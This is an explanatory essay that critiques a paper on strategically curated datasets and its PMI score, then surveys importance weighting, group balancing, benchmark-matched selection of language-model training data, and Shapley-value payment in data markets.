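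The fall in the PMI score per test image shrinks from 0.015 nats to 0.006 as size increases. The total fall grows because the score adds up evidence over all the test images. Losing a third of the data does less harm when the remaining two thirds are enough to learn most of the task.

At every size, filtering raises accuracy 2.3 to 3 times as much as removal does, though Chen and colleagues describe the two gains as similar. As with the distorted photographs, accuracy rises after an edit that should not raise it, but it rises more after the better edit.

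### Inconsistencies in the reported group sizes

For Colored MNIST with a test set of 50, 150, 150 and 50 images, the May 2025 version reports that removal left 100, 50, 50 and 100 training images. This 2:1:1:2 mix favors the groups that are rarer in the test set, so it should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy instead rose at every value of C. The most likely explanation is an error in the caption, but readers can't confirm what the curator did. The same caption gives 50, 100, 100 and 50 images after duplication, which favors the right groups but in a ratio of 1:2:2:1 instead of the test set's 1:3:3:1.

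The instructions for the digits also list the same two groups, 0s on blue and 1s on green, for both duplication and removal. Applied to the same groups, these edits shift the mix in opposite directions.

The descriptions of the wrong labels are also inconsistent. The May 2025 version describes flipping 10 labels and later correcting them, but a table caption describes deleting the flipped examples. The caption gives the training set for this test as 200 images, so 10 flips would be 5 percent. The later version gives the rate as 10 percent and describes only deletion, yet its filtering results are identical to those in the earlier table. This affects the comparison between edits, because correcting a label keeps an image that deletion would remove.

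These conflicts do not affect Corrupted CIFAR, where the group sizes for the 1:3:3:1 mix are consistent. This makes the Corrupted CIFAR results easier to trust, although the Colored MNIST results are more striking.

### Unequal comparisons

In Corrupted CIFAR, filtering deletes the 12 of 120 photographs (10 percent) whose labels the experimenters flipped, while removal deletes 40. This contradicts the claim in the later version of the paper that the two methods discard exactly the same number of examples. For Stylized ImageNet, with 480 images, the numbers would be 48 and 160.

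Some of the gap in PMI scores between filtering and removal must therefore come from the amount of data left. One control would have been to delete 40 photographs at random. If the PMI score fell by just as much, the loss would come only from having fewer photographs. If it fell by more, matching the mix had partly offset the loss, as it did in the earlier example of readings from two instruments. Random deletion also counts as strategic under the theory, so neither result would contradict it. But a buyer would want to know whether the score depends on the mix or just on the number of photographs.

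The PMI score doesn't depend only on the number of examples, since filtering out mislabeled ones raises it. But suppose a curator removes every mislabeled example from the distorted photographs and also matches the 1:3:3:1 mix. If the two effects roughly add up, accuracy would rise by about 9 points while the PMI score would fall by about 6 nats. A curator who relied on the score might then reject both changes, including the removal of mislabeled examples.

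Some of the experiments also evaluated filtering and removal on different test sets. For Stylized ImageNet, Chen and colleagues evaluated filtering on a balanced test set and removal on the 1:3:3:1 set, so the gains of 2.74 points on one and 1.00 point on the other start from different baselines.

The headline PMI change for removal on Colored MNIST is also unusual. With the 1:2:2:1 mix, the score falls by 5.2 to 6.6 nats at the four lower values of C, but by 14.0 nats at C = 200, the setting used in the headline table. Chen and colleagues do not explain the jump. The score falls at every C, so the jump affects the size of the result more than the conclusion.

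### How reliable the averages are

The averages over 10,000 runs are precise. On Colored MNIST at C = 200, with the 1:2:2:1 mix, the accuracy gains from removal and filtering differ by 0.23 points, while the standard deviations between repetitions are only 0.04 and 0.02. This precision applies to repeated sampling from the same images, and it doesn't show how the results would change with another pair of digits, another pair of distortions or a different kind of classifier.

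The change in PMI score on a single pair of datasets is much less reliable than the average change. For duplication on the digits at C = 10, with the 1:3:3:1 mix, the score fell by 2.23 nats on average, and the averages from different groups of 1,000 pairs had a standard deviation of 1.12. If the pairs are roughly independent, this implies a standard deviation of about 36 nats for the change on a single pair. Detecting the fall with reasonable confidence would take about 1,000 pairs. A researcher can sample that many from MNIST, but a buyer who has received one small dataset cannot.

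The small samples also limit what can be concluded about reweighting in general. *Learning from Failure* introduces a method that gives more weight to images on which a deliberately biased network does poorly. On the full Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 99 percent of the training images bias-aligned, the method raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 22.7 to 41.4 percent. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) tested it on three reduced versions of the dataset, where it gained at most 0.44 points over ordinary training. The effect of a reweighting method can therefore depend heavily on the amount of data, so results from 120 photographs are weak evidence about a collection of 50,000.

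### The missing test on another mix

The most important gap is that Chen and colleagues tested duplication and removal only on the target mix. To show that the gain is inflated, they would need to show that it disappears or reverses on a balanced test set or one with the opposite mix. The later version measures accuracy on a second dataset in an experiment with chatbot preference data, but that experiment compares ways of sampling examples and doesn't reweight by a planted feature.

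The inference is still reasonable. Removal deletes photographs regardless of quality, so it is unlikely to have taught the classifier more about airplanes. The gain also grows with the mismatch between the two mixes. Nam and colleagues also showed that planting a link in the training data can greatly reduce accuracy on a balanced test set.

Neither these experiments nor the binary version of Colored MNIST by Arjovsky and colleagues shows whether the classifiers in the reweighting experiments would lose half a point or five points on a balanced test set. The planted links in these experiments were much stronger, with at least 95 percent of the training images bias-aligned, compared with 75 percent after an edit to the 1:3:3:1 mix. In the binary version, the training links were closer in strength, at 80 and 90 percent, and accuracy fell to 17.1 percent on the reversed test set. But label noise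 in that version made colour a better predictor of the label than shape, which is not true of clean images of 0 and 1.

With two labels and two colours, even a balanced test set would hide part of the harm, because half of its images are bias-aligned. Lee and colleagues had this problem with a dataset of faces in which age was the label and gender was the misleading feature. They left the bias-aligned faces out of the test set because a classifier could get them right by relying on gender.

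Chen and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the change in accuracy for each of the four groups on their existing test sets, which contain images from all four. Accuracy on any mix is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share, so readers could then calculate the gain or loss on a balanced mix, a reversed mix or any other.

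## When reweighting on such features is a sound correction

Researchers who want a classifier to ignore background colour often copy, delete or weight training images by colour. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of edit, but it is a standard remedy for spurious correlations and often works on the usual benchmarks, so not every such edit is manipulation.

### Importance weighting

In statistics, the general method is *importance weighting*. A researcher has examples from one distribution, p_train, but wants a model that does well on another, p_test. Each example gets the weight

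w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain why reweighting works in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* When each training example is weighted by p_test(x)/p_train(x), p_train(x) cancels in the average over the training distribution, which leaves the average over the test distribution. The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The method requires every kind of input in the test data to also occur in the training data, since no weight can make up for missing examples.

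For Corrupted CIFAR with the 1:3:3:1 test mix, this ratio gives the groups weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The curator's duplication weights them in the same proportion, so it is importance weighting with the test set as the target.

The classical theory comes from a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira and covers *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Shimodaira showed that weighting matters when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth.

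For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x² but the model is a straight line. The training data have equal numbers of points at x = 0, 1 and 2, while 80 percent of the test data are at x = 2 and 10 percent at each of the other two points. An ordinary fit has a mean squared error of 0.144 on the test data, and a fit weighted to match the test data has 0.078. The weighted line fits better where most of the test points are and worse elsewhere. On the original training mix, its error is 0.255, compared with 0.222 for the ordinary line.

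Now suppose the true relationship is a straight line and the measurements of y are noisy. Both fits are right on average, but the weighted one relies mostly on a third of the data, so the part of its test error that comes from noise is about 13 percent larger. With more extreme weights the increase can be much larger, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites findings that weighting can greatly increase variance.

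A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting (*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, 2024). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) combines fits made with different powers. It proves that when the model is correct, the combination concentrates near the unweighted fit. The proof covers only linear models with squared error.

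Reweighting by group isn't always a correction for covariate shift, because the weights depend on the label as well as the input. A clear digit shape determines the label in both datasets, but when the shape is ambiguous, changing the mix of groups changes how likely each label is given the colour. Even a perfect model of the training data would then give the wrong probabilities for the test set, so a correction can help whether or not the model is misspecified.

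### Balancing the groups

The usual remedy removes an existing link between the feature and the label, which is the opposite of what the edit by Chen and colleagues does. In collection A of the coloured digits, where most 0s are on blue and most 1s on green, deleting 100 images from each of the two larger groups leaves 50 in every group. A rule based on colour is then right only half the time on the training images, so training doesn't favour it.

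The earlier worked example, with a shape score and a feature that agrees with the label three times out of four, shows what each direction does to the groups:

| Test images | Balanced training set | 1:3:3:1 training set |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agrees with label | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| Feature disagrees with label | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| Average on a 1:3:3:1 test set | 84.1% | 87.3% |

The edit by Chen and colleagues moves a classifier from the middle column to the last one, and group balancing reverses this. Balancing lowers average accuracy on a skewed test set by 3.2 points but raises accuracy on the worst-performing groups by 16.7 points.

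Researchers therefore often judge balancing by *worst-group accuracy*, which *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines as the minimum accuracy over all groups. This measure does not depend on how common each group is in the test set, whereas average accuracy, as *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses it, assumes that the test set has a similar group mix to the original training set.

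### Resampling Colored MNIST

Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, measure how strongly a dataset links a feature Z to the label Y:

bias = I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

The bias is the mutual information between feature and label divided by the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the input. It runs from 0 to 1. With two equally common labels, a balanced mix of the four feature-label combinations has a bias of 0, and a 1:3:3:1 mix has a bias of 0.19.

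The method lowers this number by alternating between training a simple classifier to predict the label from the unwanted feature alone and giving more weight to the examples that classifier gets wrong. Images whose colour reveals the digit end up with low weights, and the developer can delete them.

Li and Vasconcelos trained a small network on digits coloured by class and tested it on the original greyscale digits. When colour was most strongly linked to class, accuracy on the grey digits fell almost to the 10 percent expected from guessing, though it stayed high on coloured test images. They then tried four ways of selecting training images by weight, all of which reduced the colour bias more than deleting half the images at random did, and accuracy on the grey digits improved. Chen and colleagues did not include a test set without the link or a comparison with random deletion.

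The method also improved the recognition of human actions in video, where a still frame is often enough to identify the action. Li and Vasconcelos trained a network on Kinetics, a large set of clips, and tested it on 12 shared actions in another collection, HMDB51. Mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks clips for each action, rose from 61.5 percent with all the training clips to 63.2 percent with only the quarter that were hardest to recognise from still frames. The gain is modest, and in 5 of the 12 classes precision did not rise as the bias fell.

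Li and Vasconcelos edited both the training and test clips, and all three networks they tried scored lower on the edited datasets than on the originals. The edit helped on the other collection, but a team looking only at these scores would have rejected it.

### Deleting most of the training set

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares group balancing with more complicated methods. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. *Subsampling* every group to the size of the smallest leaves 5,548 of 162,770 photographs. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 images, so subsampling leaves 224 of 4,795.

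The other two datasets are text. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and the misleading feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the misleading feature is whether it mentions a group identity such as a religion. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups reweighted | Groups subsampled | Group DRO |
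|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Group DRO, a method by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, keeps all the data and gives the most weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss. Subsampling came close to Group DRO or beat it on every dataset except MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too rare in MultiNLI to dominate training, so removing their link to the label is not worth losing data.

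The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) report that balancing raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 36 to 83 percent, a gain of 47 points, compared with 6 in the table above. One likely reason for the difference is that Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is a separate set of labelled examples used for tuning. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell by 15.6 points, averaged over the four datasets.

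Balancing the training data doesn't always lower average accuracy. In the experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 95 to 91 percent on CelebA but rose from 89 to 93 percent on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy also rose from 63 to 88 percent.

Chaudhuri and colleagues use maximum-margin classifiers to explain why deletion helps. The boundary of such a classifier depends on the most extreme training examples, and these usually lie further out in a larger group. The largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.2, while the largest of 1,000 averages about 3.2. Unequal groups therefore tilt the boundary, and making them equal restores the symmetry. If the data have no tails, as with a uniform distribution, the extremes hardly depend on group size, and deletion doesn't help in this way.

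Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether any method could do much better. Their setting has a majority group of n_maj examples, a minority group of n_min, and a test set with equal shares of both. If the rule that connects inputs to labels is the same in both groups, then in the worst case every method has an excess error of at least

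1 / (200 × [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

Excess error is the error above that of the best possible classifier. The overlap τ is 0 when the two groups have no inputs in common and 1 when their inputs have the same distribution. When overlap is small, the majority examples have almost no effect on the formula's value. Subsampling has an excess error of at most a constant times 1/n_min^(1/3), so no method can improve on its rate when overlap is small. At this rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority examples.

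Chatterji and colleagues tested how much minority examples matter, using a training set of 2,500 cat photographs and 500 dog photographs. Adding dog photographs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cat photographs brought little or no gain, even though the networks already used importance weights.

The theorem allows for better methods when the developer knows more about the shift. Images on blue and green backgrounds do not overlap as raw pixels, so in a worst-case analysis, images with the majority colour are little help with images of the other colour. A developer who knows that colour is irrelevant can convert every image to greyscale and keep all of them.

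### Why weights fade in deep networks

Weighting changes a straight-line fit because the line can't pass through every point, so the weights determine where it makes its errors. But a large neural network can classify every training image correctly. Byrd and Lipton tested whether weights still matter in that case, using 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 and weights of up to 256 to 1 in either direction.

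Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes of nine networks, which remove some random variation. The effect of the weights also faded for a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

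Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the examples nearest the decision boundary come to dominate the loss as training continues. For linear classifiers, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, and weighting or copying examples does not change that limit. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

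Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, restored some of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the regularisation setting, and theory gives little guidance on which setting produces the intended weights.

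Deleting examples can move the decision boundary, so it depends less on regularisation than reweighting does. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, weak regularisation without early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 12 points for reweighted networks and 1.5 points for subsampled ones. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that Sagawa and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that subsampling the majority group worked for models with more parameters than training examples, but giving more weight to the minority group did not.

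Stopping early also makes reweighting more like deletion. The best reweighted network for CelebA stopped after about 3 passes, and Idrissi and colleagues estimate that it had trained on only 44 percent of the majority examples by then.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has focused on balancing groups without having people label them in the training data. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) finds likely majority and minority examples, transforms the network's features, and retrains the classifier on a balanced sample. The percentages below compare it with ordinary training.

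| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 → 95.7 | 72.6 → 91.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 → 88.7 | 47.2 → 84.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.1 → 80.4 | 68.1 → 73.1 |
| CivilComments | 92.3 → 87.2 | 57.1 → 79.5 |

Average accuracy falls on all four datasets. Balancing is only one part of this method, so it can't take credit for the whole gain.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies minority images by how a fully trained network responds to small changes in them. Rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 percent and lowered accuracy in the majority groups by one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many images as there were true minority examples, but this did little harm. These results come from a single run on one dataset.

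*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights individual examples by how well they fit a reference distribution. In Waterbirds, images with backgrounds near the boundary between land and water keep fairly high weights even in a majority group. The paper reports higher worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA than other methods that use group labels only for validation.

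Simple balancing is still competitive in these comparisons. On Waterbirds, *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 92.9 percent for DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, and 89.9 percent for group DRO. It also shows that some methods depend heavily on group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong, scored 81.1 percent on CelebA with group labels in the validation set and 40.6 percent without them.

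### Why better worst-group accuracy adds no information

Blackwell's theorem applies to worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy, so a balanced subset can't beat the best use of the original dataset. Balancing helps because ordinary training minimises average loss, in which large groups count most, while the developer cares about the group with the lowest accuracy. Deleting images from the larger groups brings the training objective closer to the developer's goal.

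The experiments support this explanation. Ordinary training on the full CelebA dataset reached 79.7 percent worst-group accuracy with careful tuning, so the unbalanced data already contained much of the necessary information. Group DRO kept all the data and beat subsampling by 9 points on MultiNLI. In the cat and dog experiment, adding minority photographs raised accuracy even though the training already used weights, as expected if weights cannot replace missing evidence.

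Under Chen and colleagues' definition, creating a link and removing one are both strategic. Their PMI score might distinguish the two, but they did not test it on a skewed training set that a curator had balanced.

### Telling the two uses apart

A developer can measure the link between the feature and the label before and after an edit, for example with Li and Vasconcelos's bias formula. If the link weakens, the feature becomes less useful to the classifier for predicting the label. But if the edit strengthens the link to match one test set, a higher score on that set may come entirely from the feature.

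Per-group accuracy shows which groups gain and which lose. The average alone can't distinguish a general improvement from one that harms some groups, as in the worked example.

Strengthening a link can still be justified if the test set has the same mix as the data the classifier will be used on. Suppose a hospital knows that three quarters of its pneumonia patients have their X-rays taken on one scanner, that three quarters of its other patients use a second one, and that this will continue. If its training data are balanced, matching them to the hospital's mix is ordinary importance weighting, and the gain of 3.2 points in the worked example would be real. If the test set had this mix only by accident, the reweighting would not be justified. The hospital's gain also lasts only as long as the link does. If the two groups of patients swapped scanners, the classifier would do worse than one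 trained on balanced data.

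## Choosing data to resemble a benchmark in large models and data markets

The web holds far more text than a company can afford to train a language model on, so many developers pick text that resembles a target, such as Wikipedia or the questions in a *benchmark*, a standard test for comparing models. This is similar to deleting photographs by group, with two differences. Developers usually match on vocabulary or subject matter, which may be relevant to the task. They also tend to fix the amount of training in advance, so a stricter filter changes which text the model is trained on but often not how much.

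### Matching word counts

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, applied importance weights to text. They could not estimate how common each whole document is, since few documents occur twice. Their method, DSIR, uses simple surface features instead:

1. List every word in a document and every pair of neighbouring words. "Doctors enrolled patients" gives three words and two pairs.
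2. Assign each item to one of 10,000 buckets by a fixed rule, and count the items in each bucket.
3. Measure each bucket's share of the target text, p_j, and of the raw collection, q_j.
4. Give each document a weight, and draw documents at random in proportion to their weights, never taking the same one twice.

The weight w comes from

log w = sum over buckets j of z_j × log(p_j / q_j)

where z_j is the document's count for bucket j. If a word is ten times as common in the target as in the raw collection, each occurrence multiplies the document's weight by ten, and three occurrences multiply it by 1,000. Since DSIR never repeats a document, it corresponds to removal rather than duplication.

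Xie and colleagues further trained the language model RoBERTa on 25 million of the 1.6 billion passages in The Pile and tested it on eight classification tasks involving scientific papers, news and reviews. For each task, DSIR selected passages to resemble the task's training inputs, without using the labels. The average F1 score, a measure of classification quality out of 100, was 82.2 without the extra training, 82.6 with random passages, 83.5 with text that people had chosen for each field, and 83.8 with DSIR.

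These gains are much smaller than the losses from matching data to the wrong target. When Xie and colleagues gave each task the least suitable of the eight selections, F1 was on average 6 percent lower than with the matched selection. The largest drop was 30 percent, on a task about one-sided news articles.

Vocabulary isn't a non-essential feature in the way that background colour is. Passages with biomedical words also contain biomedical facts, and a model that can read only 25 million passages may learn more of those facts from a matched selection than from a random one. But matching on one feature can shift another that the developer never considered. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares DSIR with another word-matching filter, reports that DSIR favours short documents. The reason is in the formula. Averaged over the raw collection, the log-ratio is

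sum over buckets j of q_j × log(p_j / q_j)

This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence with its sign reversed, so it is never above zero. If it averages −0.05 per item, a typical document with 200 items has a log-weight of −10, and one with 1,000 items has −50. Dividing by the number of items reduces this penalty on longer documents, but the length-adjusted version did worse on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test outside the target.

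### Matching benchmark questions

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi and colleagues select training text by its similarity to benchmark questions. They convert 10 million web documents and more than 14,000 benchmark examples into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. They then rank the documents by similarity to each benchmark example, and a document's score is its best rank. They train a simple classifier to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and use it to rate the whole collection. Finally, they keep the highest-rated documents, up to 10 percent of the text.

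They tested the method, BETR, with two sets of benchmarks. *Core* has ten common benchmarks covering school science, trivia, everyday reasoning and language, and *Noncore* has 39 others. The table gives average scores for models with about 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The comparison filter, DCLM-Baseline, favours text that resembles online explanations and answers to instructions.

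| Training text | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Matched to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Matching to Core raised the Core score by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline and lowered the Noncore score by 2.1. The paper's title stresses the gain, while Chen and colleagues cite the result as evidence that matching "significantly degrades performance on other tasks". Both descriptions are incomplete. The loss is relative to another filter, whose developers had also tested candidate versions against benchmarks, so it does not show that matching is worse than no filter. Matching raised the Core score by 3.2 points over unfiltered text, which scored 63.3. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that a model trained on unfiltered text would need 4.7 times as much computation to do as well.

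Matching to Noncore did not lower scores on either set, but it beat DCLM-Baseline by only 0.1 points on its own targets. A broad target may therefore avoid most of the loss but also give up most of the gain. Mizrahi and colleagues found that Core scores did not improve when they increased the number of Noncore targets from one to five, but rose steadily as they added more.

The trade-off is much sharper with a single target. In a smaller experiment, with 140 billion tokens, they matched the text to one Core benchmark at a time. The model matched to WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, scored 72.2 percent on it, the best in that experiment. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, the same model scored 27.7 percent, barely above guessing, while the model matched to MMLU scored 53.0 percent.

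BETR doesn't need the test questions. The main experiments used only the benchmarks' training examples where these existed, and the developers removed from one of the two text collections any passages that overlapped with Core test questions. Targeting the test questions directly gave a Core score of 62.4, compared with 62.3 for the training examples. Similarly, a curator of coloured digits needs to know only the four groups' shares of the test set, not the images in it. Checking a dataset for copied test questions would not detect either kind of matching.

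Even so, BETR is a poor example of strategic curation as Chen and colleagues define it, because its benchmark examples include questions with correct answers, which are outside information about the task. A selection that uses these examples can depend on θ through more than the original text, so the Markov chain is not guaranteed to hold.

The fixed training budget also means that deleting data need not reduce how much distinct text the model trains on. Keeping a tenth of the larger collection's 24 trillion tokens leaves 2.4 trillion, more than the 1.4 trillion used in training, so the filtered model trains on as much distinct text as the unfiltered one, apart from near-duplicates. In Corrupted CIFAR, by contrast, removal cut the training set from 120 photographs to 80. A tenth of the second text collection is only 630 billion tokens, so the filtered model trains on each document about twice,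 but matching to Core still gained 1.6 points over DCLM-Baseline.

The best amount of filtering depends on the computing budget. Mizrahi and colleagues fitted the formula

percentage of text to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. It gives 4 percent for a budget of 10²⁰ operations and about 22 percent for 10²³. Larger models therefore do best with looser matching. The accuracy gain from removal on the stylised cats and dogs also shrank as the datasets grew, although the cause there may be different.

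### Keeping only English captions

A filter can make training data resemble a benchmark even if nobody designed it to. Models that learn from pictures and captions often train only on pairs with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this filter on SigLIP, a model that learns which caption belongs to which image. One version trained on English pairs and another on pairs from around the world, with non-English captions machine-translated into English. Each version trained on 10 billion pairs, and the results are averages of three runs.

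| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, object recognition | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street, household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE, objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |

The English filter improved results on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and worsened them on the more international tests. For example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. All of these differences in test results were statistically significant.

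On Dollar Street, the English-only model was 29.9 percent accurate for the lowest-income households and 62.4 percent accurate for the highest-income ones. Training on worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. A developer who checked only ImageNet and COCO would have kept the English filter, and Pouget and colleagues suggest that the prominence of these two benchmarks helped make such filtering standard.

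Caption language is closer to being a non-essential feature than vocabulary is. Once you can see that a picture shows a stove, knowing the language of its caption doesn't help you predict the label. But language is correlated with what stoves look like, because people in different places own different stoves. The filter therefore deletes useful pictures along with the captions. The coloured digits don't have this problem, because 0s on blue have the same shapes as 0s on green.

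Pouget and colleagues also found that training order matters. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs matched or beat the English-only models on the Western benchmarks and did better on the international ones. Models trained first on English pairs stayed behind on the international tests even after further training on worldwide data. Adapting to a target late, after training on everything, hurt performance on the international tests much less than deleting the other data at the start.

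Chen and colleagues list this paper among examples of filtering that improves data quality, although it argues against a common filter.

### Three ways to pick preference data

In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested the PMI score on preference data for reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. They used about 55,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, from the Skywork collection. The data are mostly synthetic and technical. They held out 5,000 random pairs as a test set, then selected training sets of 5,000 pairs from the rest in three ways.

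To measure how similar two examples are, they used *gradients*, which describe how a model's parameters would change in response to each example. They computed these with the language model Qwen3-1.7B and compressed the gradient for each answer to 1,024 numbers. For the diverse selection, they divided the examples into clusters and took the same number from each. For the redundant selection, they started with one random example and kept adding examples that closely resembled one already chosen. The third selection was random.

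They then trained Qwen3-1.7B as a reward model on each selection. Besides the Skywork test set, they used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which records the preferences of Reddit users in 18 communities.

| Selection | PMI score | Skywork test accuracy | SHP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 40.97 | 92.16% | 57.60% |
| Random | 40.49 | 92.24% | 57.48% |
| Redundant | 25.80 | 92.61% | 57.12% |

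The redundant selection has the highest accuracy on Skywork and the lowest on SHP. The PMI score ranks the selections in the same order as SHP accuracy, even though it was computed from Skywork data alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the score is a good proxy for how well a model generalises.

The differences are too small to support that conclusion. The highest and lowest accuracies are 0.45 points apart on Skywork and 0.48 points apart on SHP, and the paper gives error bars only for the PMI scores. With 5,000 test pairs, each Skywork accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test pairs alone, although testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. With only three items to rank, the PMI score would match the SHP order by chance one time in six. All three models also did poorly on SHP, where guessing would give 50 percent.

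The PMI score drops so much partly because Chen and colleagues calculate it by fitting a logistic regression to the same kind of gradients that they used to find redundant examples. A selection with little variety in its gradients gives that regression less to learn from, regardless of how the selection affects a reward model.

The experiment also varies the diversity of the examples rather than a non-essential feature. The test pairs are a random sample of the collection, so the random selection has the same expected mix as the test set, while the redundant selection does not match it. If the redundant selection really did score higher on Skywork, the cause must be something other than a matching mix, perhaps that it concentrates on the most common kinds of example. The result is a reason to test larger samples and more selections, but it provides little evidence about the coloured digits.

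### Paying for data by its effect on a test

In a data market, editing a dataset to raise its test score can also raise its price. Suppose a seller offers the 120 distorted photographs, and a buyer pays $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy on the 1:3:3:1 test set. Deleting 40 photographs raised accuracy by 1.86 points on average, so the seller would earn about $1,860 more by supplying a third fewer photographs. The buyer would get a better classifier for that mix but lose photographs that would help with any other mix.

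When a dataset has several contributors, the buyer also has to divide the payment. A common proposal is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, define it for a single example out of n as

value = (1/n) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

Δ_j is the average gain, usually in test accuracy, from adding the example to a set of j − 1 others. The same formula works if each contributor supplies a whole dataset. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that the values of all the examples add up to the score of the full dataset. Paying a seller who owns every example by Shapley value is therefore the same as paying by test accuracy, and rewards the same deletions. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) addresses how the structure of the validation data distorts these values.

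A seller can earn more by submitting copies of a dataset, even if the copies don't change the buyer's accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben each offer a dataset that would raise accuracy by 12 points, and the two together also raise it by 12 because they contain much the same information. If the buyer pays $1,000 a point, Ana and Ben have $12,000 to divide. For each dataset, Δ₁ is 12 and Δ₂ is 0, so they get $6,000 each. Ana then submits a copy of her dataset under another name. With three datasets, Δ₁ is still 12 and the other terms are 0, so each dataset is worth $4,000. Ana now gets $8,000 and Ben gets $4,000. If Ana submitted her dataset k times and Ben submitted his once, her share would be k/(k + 1). The buyer pays $12,000 however many copies Ana submits, and so has no financial reason to investigate.

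*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) shows the same effect in simulations where a "packager" copies a dataset that other people created. The creators' share falls as the packager adds copies. The paper proposes giving the creators the whole value of the original data and paying the packager only for any improvement. To do this, the buyer has to know which version came first, so in Ana's case the buyer would have to be able to recognise her second account as a copy of her first.

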